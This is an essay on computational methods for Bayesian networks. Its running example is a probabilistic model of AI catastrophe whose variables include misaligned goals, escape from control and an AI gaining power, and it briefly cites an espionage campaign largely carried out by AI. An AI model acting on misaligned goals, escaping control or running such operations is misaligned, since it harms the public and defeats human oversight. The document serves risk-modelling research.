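To enter evidence, the algorithm sets to zero every entry that contradicts it and passes the messages again. If the evidence is that someone has built an AGI, the entries in each group's table then add up to 0.322 instead of 1. That total is the probability of the evidence, and dividing by it gives the updated probabilities:

P(AIX | Bu) = 0.01576 / 0.32176 = 0.0490.

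The simulated figure in Pilditch's post is 5.32%. Pilditch cautions that this conditional probability takes no account of when before 2070 the build happened.

*Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) demonstrates the same procedure on a medical network for newborns with congenital heart disease. The network has 20 variables and more than a billion joint states, but no group in its junction tree has more than four variables. A report of thickened heart muscle enters the tree in a two-variable group at the edge. Messages carry its effect to the disease variable, where the probability of one heart defect rises from 22% to 64%. If the tree already holds the results of earlier passes, new evidence in a single group requires only an outward pass from that group.

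If someone forces the build instead, the arrows from BFe, De and In into Bu disappear:

P(AIX | do(Bu)) = 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × (0.405 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.10) = 0.0273.

Most of the gap between 4.90% and 2.73% comes from whether a viable design exists. Observing a build proves that one does, while forcing a build leaves the probability at 0.65. Forcing the build and assuming a viable design gives a 4.19% probability of catastrophe. The rest of the gap comes from the incentive. When all three dangers are present, observing a build raises the probability of an incentive from 0.405 to 0.564.

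The 2.73% figure includes cases in which someone builds an AGI without a viable design, which the original tables rule out. The 4.19% figure is therefore more relevant to a government deciding whether to let a developer build a system from a working design.

The two passes update every variable, so the same tree gives all the following probabilities. The last column shows which conditions probably came before a catastrophe, given that one has happened, a question Pilditch suggests for further work.

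| Variable | No evidence | AGI built, observed | AGI built, forced | Catastrophe observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFe (build feasible) | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 100% |
| De (viable design) | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Op (opaque AI) | 50.0% | 56.5% | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| SSu (susceptible system) | 20.0% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| SBl (blind users) | 40.0% | 38.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| MAG (misaligned goals) | 44.2% | 65.0% | 44.2% | 100% |
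| CCo (escapes control) | 44.2% | 64.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
| Po (sufficient power) | 13.0% | 19.5% | 13.0% | 100% |
| In (incentive) | 65.8% | 72.5% | 65.8% | 92.5% |
| Bu (AGI built) | 32.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AIX (catastrophe) | 1.58% | 4.90% | 2.73% | 100% |

Conditioning on a catastrophe raises the probability that the AI is opaque (Op) from 50% to 92.6%. The probability of catastrophe is 2.92% if the AI is opaque and 0.23% if users can recognise its dangers. Because Op has no parents, these are also the probabilities of catastrophe when Op is set by intervention. In this network, making AI transparent would therefore cut the overall probability of catastrophe by about 85%. But that result depends heavily on the 0.01 probability that people would still want an AI they knew to be misaligned and uncontrollable, and Pilditch calls the incentive figures speculative.

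### Variable elimination

Variable elimination answers a query without building a tree. It applies the removal procedure that produced the groups directly to the probability tables. Dechter (2013), in *Bucket elimination*, describes it as sorting the tables into buckets, one for each variable. To remove a variable, the algorithm multiplies the tables in its bucket and sums the variable out. It then places the resulting table in the bucket of whichever of that table's variables is due for removal next. The query variable stays until the end.

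To compute P(AIX), one can remove SSu, SBl, BFe, Op and De, then the parents of AIX. This leaves a table with two entries, 0.0158 and 0.9842. The work is essentially an inward pass with the AIX group as the root.

Without an outward pass, the method needs a new run for each query, as Dechter notes. Finding the probabilities of all eleven variables in Pilditch's network would take eleven runs, while the junction tree needs five messages inward and five outward. Modellers can also reuse the tree when they revise the probabilities.

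Elimination is the better choice for a single question, because it can use an order suited to that question and skip tables that do not affect the answer. It is also easy to program. One of Dechter's students wrote a working version within a few weeks of learning about it.

Both methods can also find the most probable complete scenario by taking the largest value over each variable's states, instead of the sum, and recording which state produced it. Given a catastrophe in Pilditch's network, the most probable scenario is that all eleven variables are true, with a probability of 49.5%. Finding the most probable states of only some variables can take more computation, because the algorithm generally has to sum out the others first, which may rule out the best elimination order.

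### The cost formula

Suppose a network has n variables with d states each, and the elimination order has width w. The largest group then has w + 1 variables, so its table has dʷ⁺¹ entries. To remove a variable, the algorithm works through its group's table once, multiplying the entries and adding over the variable's states. It does this n times, so the total cost is at most about

n × dʷ⁺¹

steps. The exact number also depends on how many tables the algorithm multiplies at each removal. Passing messages in both directions roughly doubles the work, but does not change how the cost grows. In Pilditch's network, the formula gives 11 × 2⁶ = 704. The actual groups have only 200 entries in total, because most are smaller than the largest and some removals need no separate group.

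Doubling the number of variables at the same width doubles the running time, while adding one to the width multiplies it by d. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that no exact method has a running time that grows only polynomially with treewidth.

In *A Comparison of Lauritzen-Spiegelhalter, Hugin, and Shenoy-Shafer Architectures for Computing Marginals*, Lepar and Shenoy (2013) generated 20,000 random networks for each of several settings. With up to six states per variable, the Hugin version of message passing required an average of 2,833 arithmetic operations for sparse networks of 20 variables, and 57,370 for networks with only 10 variables but many more connections.

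The three versions in the comparison differ mainly in how they avoid double counting. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's original version divides the sending group's table by the message immediately after sending it. The Hugin version stores the message between the two groups and divides there, where the tables are smaller. The Shenoy-Shafer version avoids division by building the message to each neighbour from the messages of all the other neighbours, using a tree in which no group has more than three neighbours.

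Lepar and Shenoy found that Hugin needed about 6% more operations than Shenoy-Shafer when variables had up to three states, and about 40% more when they had up to six. Adding a two-state variable to the largest group has a bigger effect than either of these differences, because it doubles the size of that group's table. For a network with a large treewidth, a better elimination order therefore matters more than the choice between Hugin and Shenoy-Shafer.

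### Memory runs out first

The algorithm has to store its tables as well as compute them. The estimates below assume 8 bytes per entry, the usual size of a number in scientific software, and a computer that processes a billion entries per second. They cover only the largest group's table, and a network may have many groups of that size.

| States per variable | Width | Entries in largest table | Memory | Time for one pass through the table |
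|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 64 | 512 bytes | less than a microsecond |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million | 17 MB | 0.002 seconds |
| 2 | 30 | 2.1 billion | 17 GB | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 40 | 2.2 trillion | 18 TB | 37 minutes |
| 5 | 12 | 1.2 billion | 10 GB | 1.2 seconds |

A good workstation can hold the table at width 30. At width 40, the calculation would still take less than an hour, but the table would need 18 TB of working memory, which few single computers have. *A scheme for approximating probabilistic inference* (2013) gives memory as the reason elimination is unsuitable for problems with large width.

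The last row matters for expert elicitation, where modellers often replace true and false with a scale such as very low, low, medium, high and very high. At width 12, the largest table takes up 66 kilobytes with two states per variable and 10 gigabytes with five, even though the diagram is the same.

An algorithm can save memory by doing more separate calculations. Dechter combines elimination with conditioning by fixing a few variables, running elimination for each combination of their states and adding up the results. Suppose a network of two-state variables has width 40, and fixing ten variables lowers the width to 30. The algorithm then needs 1,024 runs, but the largest table in each takes 17 GB instead of 18 TB. At just over two seconds per run, the total is still about 37 minutes.

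This is the best case, because fixing one variable can lower the width by at most one. If the modellers have to fix 20 variables to reach width 30, the number of runs rises to about a million and the time to more than three weeks. In the published discussion of the 1988 paper, Frank Kelly recommended conditioning when the number of combinations is small, but added that any general exact method would still have to deal with distributions over large state spaces.

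### How the query changes the cost

The treewidth of the full network determines how much computation it takes to find every variable's probability when there is no evidence. A single query can take less, because some variables may not affect the answer and others may have known values.

An unobserved variable can be dropped if it is neither in the query nor an ancestor (a parent, a parent's parent and so on) of a variable in the query or the evidence. For example, the message from the AIX group is all ones because the probabilities that a catastrophe does and does not happen add up to one, whatever the state of AIX's parents. Summing out AIX therefore leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. Once AIX is dropped, the same argument applies to any other variable that meets the condition and no longer has children.

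The probability of misaligned goals, for instance, depends only on SBl, De and MAG, so the algorithm can ignore the other eight variables and the width falls from 5 to 2. Computing the probability of a build requires every variable except AIX, and the width is 4. But the catastrophe query allows no pruning, because every other variable in the network is an ancestor of AIX. This will often be true of risk models, since modellers usually add a variable because they think it affects the final outcome.

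An observed variable drops out of the tables because the algorithm keeps only the entries that match the variable's observed state. Dechter's method processes observed variables first and inserts the known value into each table separately, instead of multiplying the tables together. This can break up large groups of variables. Pilditch's network has two groups of six variables, and Bu belongs to both. Observing Bu reduces each group to five, which lowers the width to 4 and the total number of table entries from 200 to 128.

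Observing De does not lower the width, although De has more neighbours than Bu. De belongs to the core but not to the AIX group, so that group still has six variables. Observing a variable lowers the width only if the variable belongs to every group of the largest size.

Evidence can also increase the computation a query needs, because observing a common effect links its causes. Once Bu (whether an AGI exists) is observed, the algorithm must keep BFe, De and In in one factor, even though Bu is no longer a variable. All of Bu's ancestors also become relevant. Computing the prior probability of misaligned goals (44.2%) requires three variables, but the probability given that an AGI has been built (65.0%) requires nine besides Bu.

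Forcing Bu creates no such link. It removes the arrows into Bu, so BFe has no path to the catastrophe and the algorithm can drop BFe.

| Query | Answer | Variables left after pruning and fixing | Width | Total table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(MAG) | 44.2% | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| P(MAG given Bu) | 65.0% | 9 | 4 | 96 |
| P(Bu) | 32.2% | 10 | 4 | 104 |
| P(AIX) | 1.58% | 11 | 5 | 200 |
| P(AIX given Bu) | 4.90% | 10 | 4 | 128 |
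| P(AIX if Bu is forced) | 2.73% | 9 | 4 | 104 |

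## Modelling choices that raise treewidth

Pilditch's network has a treewidth of 5, so a computer can answer any query on it almost instantly. A fuller model of AI risk would probably add correlated factors, incident reports, yearly time steps and finer scales. Some of these additions add almost no computation, but others can make exact inference impossible in practice.

### Correlated factors

Suppose a model has ten risk factors, such as an AI system's skill at writing malware, evading detection and deceiving people, and the modeller believes they are all correlated. The modeller could draw an arrow between every pair. The ten factors then form a clique, so the width is 9. The last factor has the other nine as parents and needs a table of 512 rows, and the ten tables together have 1,023 rows.

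Another option is to add one hidden common cause, such as general capability, with an arrow to each factor. If the factors are independent once the level of general capability is known, no other arrows are needed. The diagram is then a star with a treewidth of 1, and its tables have 21 rows in total.

Adding a common cause with at most one parent to any network raises the treewidth by at most 1, however many factors it affects. If the new variable is added to every group in the best junction tree, the largest group grows by one. The tree remains valid because every new edge in the moral graph joins the new variable to another variable, and the two share a group. This argument doesn't work if the common cause has several parents, because moralising also joins those parents to each other.

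A common cause can also add the missing dependence in Pilditch's network between the feasibility of a build (BFe) and a viable design (De). Adding investment as a cause of both leaves the treewidth at 5, because BFe and De already share an edge. Adding a general capability variable with arrows into De, MAG, CCo and Po also leaves it at 5. If that variable also has arrows into In and Bu, it joins the clique of six and raises the treewidth to 6.

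Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and give correlation as a reason to keep risk models small. The number of pairwise correlations grows quadratically, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten. They add that most current models assume independence, although AI capabilities "tend to move in tandem". In a Bayesian network, linking every pair of variables makes the clique's table grow exponentially. Going from ten to twenty binary variables increases the number of pairs from 45 to 190, but the table grows from 1,024 entries to about a million. If capabilities move together because AI systems are improving in general, a common cause represents this with much smaller tables.

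The common cause is less flexible, however. Let g be the probability that general capability is high, and let dᵢ be the amount by which high capability raises the probability of factor i. The covariance of factors i and j is then

g(1 − g) × dᵢ × dⱼ,

so g and ten values of d determine all 45 covariances. If malware and evasion skills are more closely linked than this formula allows, the modeller can add an arrow between them, which raises the star's treewidth from 1 to 2.

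Modellers should keep the common cause in the diagram even though nobody can observe it directly, because summing it out in advance would join all ten factors and bring back the width of 9. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) describes a similar problem in civil engineering. When observations at n locations depend on a set of correlated conditions, removing those conditions from the network leaves one observation variable with the other n − 1 as parents, which can make the model impractical even for a moderate number of locations.

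### Incident reports

In their white paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing risk networks against new incidents. One of their examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. In the network, an incident report is an effect, with an arrow pointing to it from each possible cause.

If a report could stem from any of n factors, its family has n + 1 variables and the treewidth is at least n. Observing the report leaves its causes connected to each other, so the treewidth is still at least n − 1. The algorithm can prune unobserved reports, so inference that needs little computation at first can need much more as evidence arrives.

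In Pilditch's network, observing a report that could stem from any of the five parentless variables raises the width from 5 to 6. If it could stem from any variable except AIX, the width rises to 9 and the largest table has 1,024 entries.

Vague incident reports raise treewidth the most because they have the most possible causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, incident data often show that something happened without giving details of the tools or AI capabilities involved. When investigators rule out a cause, the modeller can remove the arrow from that cause to the report. Observing a report does not raise the treewidth if the report has only one possible cause, or if its causes already share a group in the best junction tree.

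Many reports with only a few causes each can also produce a large width. If one report could be caused by A or B, another by B or C, and a third by A or C, the reports join the three factors in a triangle. Fifteen such two-cause reports can join six factors in a clique. In *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, Gao (2012) studied a model with n factors and m reports, where each report has d possible causes chosen at random. For large n, the treewidth almost certainly stays small if the number of reports per factor, m/n, is below one threshold, and grows in proportion to n if m/n is above another.

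| Possible causes per report | Treewidth stays small below | Treewidth grows with n above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 reports per factor | 1.18 reports per factor |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The proof relies on the fact that if a graph has a small treewidth, removing a small set of variables splits it into two unconnected parts, each with at least a third of the remaining variables. Apart from causes in the small set, all the causes of any one report must then be in the same part. If the parts contain one third and two thirds of the factors, a random report with three causes meets this condition with a probability of about

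(1/3)³ + (2/3)³ = 1/3.

A more even split makes this less likely. The probability that all m reports meet the condition is therefore at most about 1/3ᵐ. There are at most 2ⁿ ways to divide the factors into two parts, so the expected number of suitable splits is at most about 2ⁿ/3ᵐ. If m is more than 0.63n, this number approaches zero as n grows. The full proof also counts the ways to choose the small set, which makes little difference if the set is a small enough fraction of the factors.

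Gao's result shows how quickly treewidth can grow, but it doesn't predict the treewidth of a particular model. With as many three-cause reports as factors, the inequality in the proof guarantees a treewidth of only about 3% of the number of factors, though the true value is probably much higher. Real incidents also cluster around the same factors, and a hundred reports about the same four factors link only those four.

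This problem occurs in medical diagnosis. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011) studies a diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, based on statistics and expert knowledge. Like incident reports, the findings are effects with many possible causes. In a standard set of difficult cases, the median number of positive findings was 36 and the median size of the largest clique was 151.5 variables. A table for 151 two-state variables would have more than 10⁴⁵ entries, which makes the junction tree impractical. The special form of the network's tables (noisy-OR) allows shortcuts in easier cases.

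### Time and feedback

A Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle, so it cannot directly show that more capable AI speeds up AI research, which produces more capable AI. Modellers have to make a copy of each variable for every year and draw arrows from one year's copies to the next. The result is called a dynamic Bayesian network, and each year's copies form a time slice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says this is feasible but greatly increases the number of parameters.

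Repeating the variables for each year can raise the treewidth, even if each variable has few parents. The usual method works forward in time, summing out one year's variables before moving on to the next. Summing out a variable links its neighbours to one another, including the variables it affects in the following year. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013) gives an example with few arrows in which no independence remains among the variables by the third time slice, or by the second once evidence is observed.

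If k two-state variables persist from year to year and all become dependent, the table passed between years needs 2ᵏ entries, which is 2,048 for k = 11 and about 1.07 billion for k = 30. The step that produces this table also includes the last variable from the previous year, so its group has k + 1 variables and the width is at least k. For k = 30, the group's table takes up 17 GB. Running time grows in proportion to the number of years, but the width stays the same.

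Pilditch avoids this problem by running the network separately for each year with different inputs and leaving out effects of one year on the next. If all eleven variables persisted, the table passed between years would be as large as the full joint distribution for one year, and the junction tree would have no advantage. A computer could still easily handle the table's 2,048 entries. But letting every variable persist in a model with 30 variables per year could use up a workstation's memory, even if each year's network had a treewidth of 5.

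Modellers can limit the increase in treewidth by letting only a few variables persist from year to year. *Sufficiency, Separability and Temporal Probabilistic Models* (2013) notes that exact inference needs a joint table only for the variables that affect the next state. Suppose these are general capability, investment and regulation. Adding last year's three and this year's three to every group in the year's junction tree is enough to connect the years. The treewidth therefore rises by at most six, however many years the model covers.

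For short periods, inference may take less computation if the algorithm removes variables factor by factor instead of year by year. Suppose 30 factors are arranged in a line, and each depends on its own value and one neighbour's value in the previous year. Over five years, an algorithm that removes all five copies of one factor before moving to the next has a width of at most 6. Adding general capability as a common cause in each year raises this by at most five, to 11. An algorithm that works forward in time has a width of at least 30 if all the factors become dependent.

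Some models allow exact calculation without a full joint table. For example, if a variable's value next year is copied from one of two current variables, chosen with fixed probabilities, its probability next year is a weighted average of their current probabilities. But a catastrophe usually requires several dangers to occur together, and their separate probabilities are not enough to calculate the chance of that.

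### Finer scales

Replacing true and false with a five-point scale raises the base of the exponential in the formula for how much computation exact inference takes, but leaves the treewidth unchanged. The table below shows the effect of giving every variable in Pilditch's network the same number of states. It assumes that logic sets no rows to zero, so experts have to fill in every one.

| States per variable | Treewidth | Entries in all junction tree groups | Numbers needed from experts |
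|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 200 | 73 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,890 | 766 |
| 5 | 5 | 35,750 | 15,820 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,121,000 | 1,001,745 |

A computer can process two million entries in a few milliseconds, but no panel of experts could supply a million probabilities. In a network with a small treewidth, using more states per variable therefore makes the probabilities impractical to elicit long before it makes inference impractical to compute. Computation becomes the first limit in networks where the treewidth is large but few variables have many parents. At a width of 20, going from two states per variable to three increases the largest table from 2 million entries to about 10 billion.

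The amount of computation also depends on which variables have more states. Giving SSu ten states instead of two raises the total number of entries from 200 to 232, because SSu belongs to only one small group. Giving Bu ten states raises it to 776, because Bu belongs to both groups of six. In their white paper, Jackson and colleagues expect most variables to need only a few states, but warn that treating a step in an attack as either a success or a failure can leave out partial successes.

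Merging variables can lower the treewidth without reducing the computation needed for inference. For example, MAG and CCo could become one variable with four states, one for each combination of misaligned goals and escape from control. The treewidth would fall from 5 to 4, but all the tables would stay the same size, because every group in the junction tree that contains either variable contains both.

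### Parent divorcing

When a variable has too many parents, modellers can insert intermediate variables that each combine a few of the parents. This is called parent divorcing, and *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* attributes it to a 1989 paper by Olesen and colleagues.

In Pilditch's network, a catastrophe requires MAG, CCo, Po and Bu all to be true, so three intermediate variables can replace these four parents of AIX without changing any probabilities:

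| New or changed variable | Parents | True when | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | MAG, CCo | both are true | 4 |
| D2 | Po, Bu | both are true | 4 |
| D3 | D1, D2 | both are true | 4 |
| AIX | D3, In | probability 0.95 if both are true, 0.10 if only D3 is true, otherwise zero | 4 |

The 32 rows of the original table for AIX become 16, and only the four rows for AIX contain anything other than simple logic, but the treewidth is still 5. De, MAG, CCo, Po and In form a clique of five through the rest of the network. Bu, D1, D2 and D3 are connected, so they can be contracted into a single variable. This variable is joined to De and In through Bu, to MAG and CCo through D1, and to Po through D2, which gives a clique of six. Contraction never increases treewidth, so the treewidth before contraction must be at least 5. Removing AIX, D3, D1 and D2 first, and then the other variables in the same order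 as before, gives a width of exactly 5.

The lower bound holds however modellers divorce the parents of AIX, because the intermediate variables always connect those parents through AIX. Giving the node In a single intermediate variable for MAG, CCo and Po would not help either, because the three would still be joined as parents of the new variable.

Divorcing reduces treewidth when a variable's parents have no other connections. If an outcome has ten unrelated causes, the outcome and its causes alone give a treewidth of 10. Divorcing the causes, by combining them two at a time, lowers it to 2. But the causes of an AI catastrophe are rarely unrelated. In Pilditch's network, for example, De has many roles.

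Divorcing can also make the probabilities less accurate, because the child no longer responds separately to every combination of the original parents. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, measured this loss for an anxiety variable in a network of cardiovascular risk. They could compare each simplified table with the original because the network's tables came from a large set of health records. Anxiety had four parents and a table of 24 rows, each needing one number. Removing the least useful parent saved 12 numbers and changed the probabilities by an average of 2.7 percentage points per row. Divorcing two parents saved 16 numbers, with an average change of 2.1 points.

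These are best cases, because Drury and colleagues chose the simplified probabilities to match the known table as closely as possible. For catastrophe models, even an error of 2 percentage points could be serious, because Pilditch's total probability of catastrophe is 1.58%.

### Why a limit on parents is not enough

A network can have a large treewidth even if no variable has more than two parents. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (Nie, Mauá and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a square grid of arrows. A grid of 900 variables has a treewidth of 30, although no expert has to fill in a table with more than four rows.

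A limit on parents is enough if the diagram also has a small treewidth when one ignores the direction of the arrows and does not join the parents. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2014) makes this point about networks learned from data. To derive a bound, suppose the undirected diagram has treewidth t and no variable has more than p parents. Take its best tree decomposition and add to each bag the parents of every variable in it. Every family is now together in some bag, and the bags containing any one variable are still connected. Each bag has at most (t + 1)(p + 1) variables, so the treewidth of the network is at most

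(t + 1)(p + 1) − 1.

Modellers who divorce parents should therefore recompute the treewidth afterwards instead of relying on the smaller tables.

### Building a network under a treewidth limit

Modellers can also set a limit on treewidth and check it each time they add an arrow. An arrow from s to t adds edges from s to t and to t's other parents. All these edges involve s, so one new arrow raises the treewidth by at most 1. Elidan and Gould (2008) point out in *Learning Bounded Treewidth Bayesian Networks* that a heuristic estimate of the treewidth can rise by more.

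Their method avoids these jumps by keeping a triangulated version of the moral graph and updating it after each change. When it adds an arrow from s to t, it also joins s to every variable on certain paths from s to t or to t's other parents. These edges triangulate the new graph, and because they all involve s, no clique can grow by more than one variable. The method starts with a tree and adds arrows one chain at a time, with each chain raising the bound by at most 1.

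Other methods search for the network that best fits a data set without exceeding the treewidth limit. Nie and colleagues sample random k-trees, which are graphs with as many edges as a treewidth of k allows, and look for the best network whose moral graph is contained in one. In *Learning tractable Bayesian networks in the space of elimination orders*, Benjumeda, Bielza and Larrañaga (2019) update the elimination order whenever the search adds, removes or reverses an arrow, so it doesn't have to find a good order from scratch.

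A graph of n variables with treewidth k has at most kn − k(k + 1)/2 edges, the number in a k-tree, so a limit on treewidth also limits how many direct dependencies a model can include. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs. A treewidth of 5 allows edges between at most 485 of them, and 20 allows at most 1,790. These totals include the edges that moralising adds. Two variables without an edge between them can still be correlated through others, but the model cannot represent a direct link between them.

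Nie and colleagues cite evidence that limiting treewidth does little harm on real data sets and may even improve predictions on new data. This only weakly supports limiting treewidth in AI risk models, because there is no data set of AI catastrophes to score the alternatives against, so experts would have to judge which dependencies to leave out.

If the network already exists, modellers can look for weak links to remove. Kjærulff's *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences* (2013) found that removing a few links can greatly reduce the computation required, because the moral and fill-in edges that depended on them may disappear too.

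Pilditch's network shows what can go wrong if the link is not weak. Deleting the arrow from Po to AIX lowers the treewidth from 5 to 4, because it also removes the edge between Po and Bu. Suppose the modeller then replaces the table for AIX with the correct average over both states of Po. When the other conditions hold, the probability of catastrophe becomes 0.19 with an incentive and 0.02 without one. The overall probability of catastrophe is still 1.58%, but the answers to other queries change:

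| Query | Original network | After deleting the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| P(AIX) | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| P(AIX given Po) | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| P(AIX given not Po) | 0% | 1.4% |

The simplified network greatly understates the benefit of keeping an AI from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, and checking only the total would not reveal this error. Before deleting an arrow, modellers therefore need to compare both networks' answers to every query they intend to use, including those about possible safeguards.

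## Merging the networks of several experts

Pilditch's network is one person's account of how an AI catastrophe could happen. A panel of experts would probably disagree about the arrows as well as the numbers. In this network, misaligned goals (MAG) affect the incentive to build an AGI (In), because people who recognise the danger lose interest. Another expert might reverse that arrow, arguing that a strong incentive makes developers rush and that rushed training produces misaligned goals.

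Modellers can merge the experts' diagrams into one network, or keep the networks separate and average their results. Merging can raise treewidth sharply, even if each expert's diagram is simple.

### Fixing an order and taking the union

Putting both experts' arrows into one diagram would create a cycle between MAG and In, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. In network fusion, the modeller avoids this by first fixing one order for all the variables. The modeller then adapts each expert's diagram so that every arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one, and takes the union of the arrows.

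Adapting a diagram means reversing some arrows. To reverse an arrow from A to B, the modeller also adds arrows from A's parents to B and from B's other parents to A, so that the new diagram can represent the same joint probabilities as the old one.

Suppose the second expert's diagram matches Pilditch's except that In is a parent of MAG. The modeller chooses an order that puts Op, CCo and Po before MAG, and MAG before In. Pilditch's diagram fits this order, but the second expert's arrow from In to MAG has to be reversed, which makes Op, CCo and Po parents of MAG, and SBl and De parents of In. Each expert's network has a treewidth of 5, but the fused network has a treewidth of 6, because In and its six parents form a clique of seven. The tables have 73 rows in Pilditch's network, 69 in the second expert's and 149 in the fused network. The modeller can calculate each expert's values for the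 new rows from that expert's own network, so neither expert has to answer more questions.

A different order can require more reversals and therefore more arrows. *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1992) gives a fast algorithm that starts from one expert's diagram and adds the other's arrows one at a time, reversing those that conflict with the order so far. The resulting diagram is valid but not necessarily small.

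*Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 2013), a 1993 analysis, proves that finding the variable order that reverses the fewest arrows, or adds the fewest, is NP-hard even for two experts. Matzkevich and Abramson also considered keeping every independence that at least k of the m experts accept, but this would require considering every possible order, which is impractical for large networks. They concluded that modellers need heuristics, and warned that even adding the fewest arrows may not preserve the most independences.

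In *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, Peña (2011) looked instead for the fused diagram whose tables need the fewest probabilities. This problem is NP-hard too, and it can have several solutions that imply different independences. Peña also found and corrected errors in two procedures that Matzkevich and Abramson had proposed for adapting a diagram to an order.

### A complex union of simple diagrams

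A good order does not help if the experts' arrows together form a complex pattern. For example, 100 variables in a 10-by-10 array might represent ten risk factors (the rows) in each of ten countries (the columns). One expert believes each factor spreads from country to country, and draws only chains along the rows. Another believes the factors within a country lead to one another, and draws only chains down the columns. Each expert's network has a treewidth of 1.

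If the modeller orders the variables row by row, both diagrams fit without reversals. The moral graph of their union contains a 10-by-10 grid, so its treewidth is at least 10. Removing the variables row by row shows that it is exactly 10.

### Genetic search with pruning before fusion

Full fusion includes a dependency even if only one expert asserts it. *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with 100 networks. Ninety-nine are identical and have a treewidth of 2. The last has extra arrows and a treewidth of 5, and full fusion essentially reproduces it.

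The method measures the distance between two diagrams by counting the edges that appear in only one of their moral graphs. In this example, the average distance from the 100 inputs is 5.94 for the full fusion and 0.06 for a diagram that follows the majority. The method searches for the diagram with the lowest average distance, subject to a treewidth limit that the modeller sets.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the better members of a population of 100 candidate solutions. Each candidate is a list of arrows to keep from the experts' diagrams. The algorithm deletes the other arrows, fuses the diagrams and calculates the fused network's average distance from the original diagrams. If the network's treewidth exceeds the limit, the algorithm multiplies this distance by the ratio of the treewidth to the limit. For example, it doubles the distance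 if the treewidth is 6 and the limit is 3.

The algorithm scores individual arrows only at the start, by counting how many experts drew each one. It builds one or two of the first candidates by adding arrows from most to least common, skipping any that would take the fused network over the limit. It builds the others randomly, favoring common arrows. One version of the algorithm keeps or deletes an arrow in all the experts' diagrams at once. The other decides separately for each expert, which is more flexible but creates many more combinations to search.

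In one small example, three networks of treewidth 2 fuse into a network of treewidth 5. When treewidth is limited to 3, the best consensus network has treewidth 2, and its average distance from the inputs is 3, compared with 6 for the unrestricted fusion.

Torrijos and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks of 10, 30 and 50 variables and on seven networks of 20 to 56 variables from bnlearn, a public repository. They made 10, 30 or 50 altered copies of each network by randomly adding and removing arrows, then fused the copies under every treewidth limit from 2 up to just below the treewidth of the full fusion. On the artificial networks, the full fusion was on average 211.5 edges further from the inputs than the best method's result, while the version that treats all experts' copies of an arrow together was 3.5 edges further than the best.

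For the seven bnlearn networks, they also learned the probability tables from 5,000 simulated cases and compared each variable's probability with its true value:

| Diagram | Average error in probabilities | Failures to learn the tables, out of 551 |
|---|---|---|
| Input networks, on average | 0.038 | 0 |
| Genetic search, same decision for all experts | 0.041 | 4 |
| Genetic search, separate decision for each expert | 0.041 | 7 |
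| Full fusion | 0.055 | 280 |

Full fusion often failed because it produced tables too large for the 8 GB of memory available to each run. These failures matter more than the errors, since the error column covers only the cases in which fusion succeeded. The genetic search avoided nearly all these failures, but its networks were still slightly less accurate than the inputs.

### Min-cut consensus

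Counting how many experts drew an arrow ignores indirect connections. An expert who draws a path from u to v through a third variable also believes that u and v are related. *Bayesian Network Structural Consensus via Greedy Min-Cut Analysis* (Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes such paths into account. It starts from the full fusion and deletes arrows one at a time.

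To score an arrow from u to v, the algorithm examines each expert's diagram in turn. It chooses a set of variables to condition on, mainly v's other parents in the fused diagram. It keeps only u, v, the conditioning variables and their ancestors, moralises this part of the diagram and removes the conditioning variables. It then finds the minimum cut, the smallest number of edges whose removal leaves no path between u and v. If the cut is zero, u and v are independent in that expert's diagram given the conditioning variables.

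The arrow's score is the average cut across all the experts. If three of ten experts drew the arrow and nobody's diagram has another path between the two variables, the score is 0.3. The algorithm deletes the arrow with the lowest score, removes the cut edges from the experts' diagrams and recalculates the scores. It stops when every remaining score is above a threshold.

An earlier version of the paper, *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis* (Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues, 2025), works through an example with three experts and four variables:

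| Expert | Arrows |
|---|---|
| 1 | w→x, x→y, y→z |
| 2 | w→x, w→y, x→z |
| 3 | w→x, y→x, x→z |

All three diagrams imply that w and z are independent once x is known. With the order w, y, x, z, the fused diagram has the arrows w→x, w→y, y→x, x→z and y→z. It no longer implies this independence, because w can affect z through y. The arrow y→z has the lowest score, 1/3, because only the first expert's diagram connects y and z once x is known. The other arrows score 2/3 or 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm deletes y→z and stops. This restores the independence that all three experts accept, but removes the direct effect of y on z that the first expert believes in.

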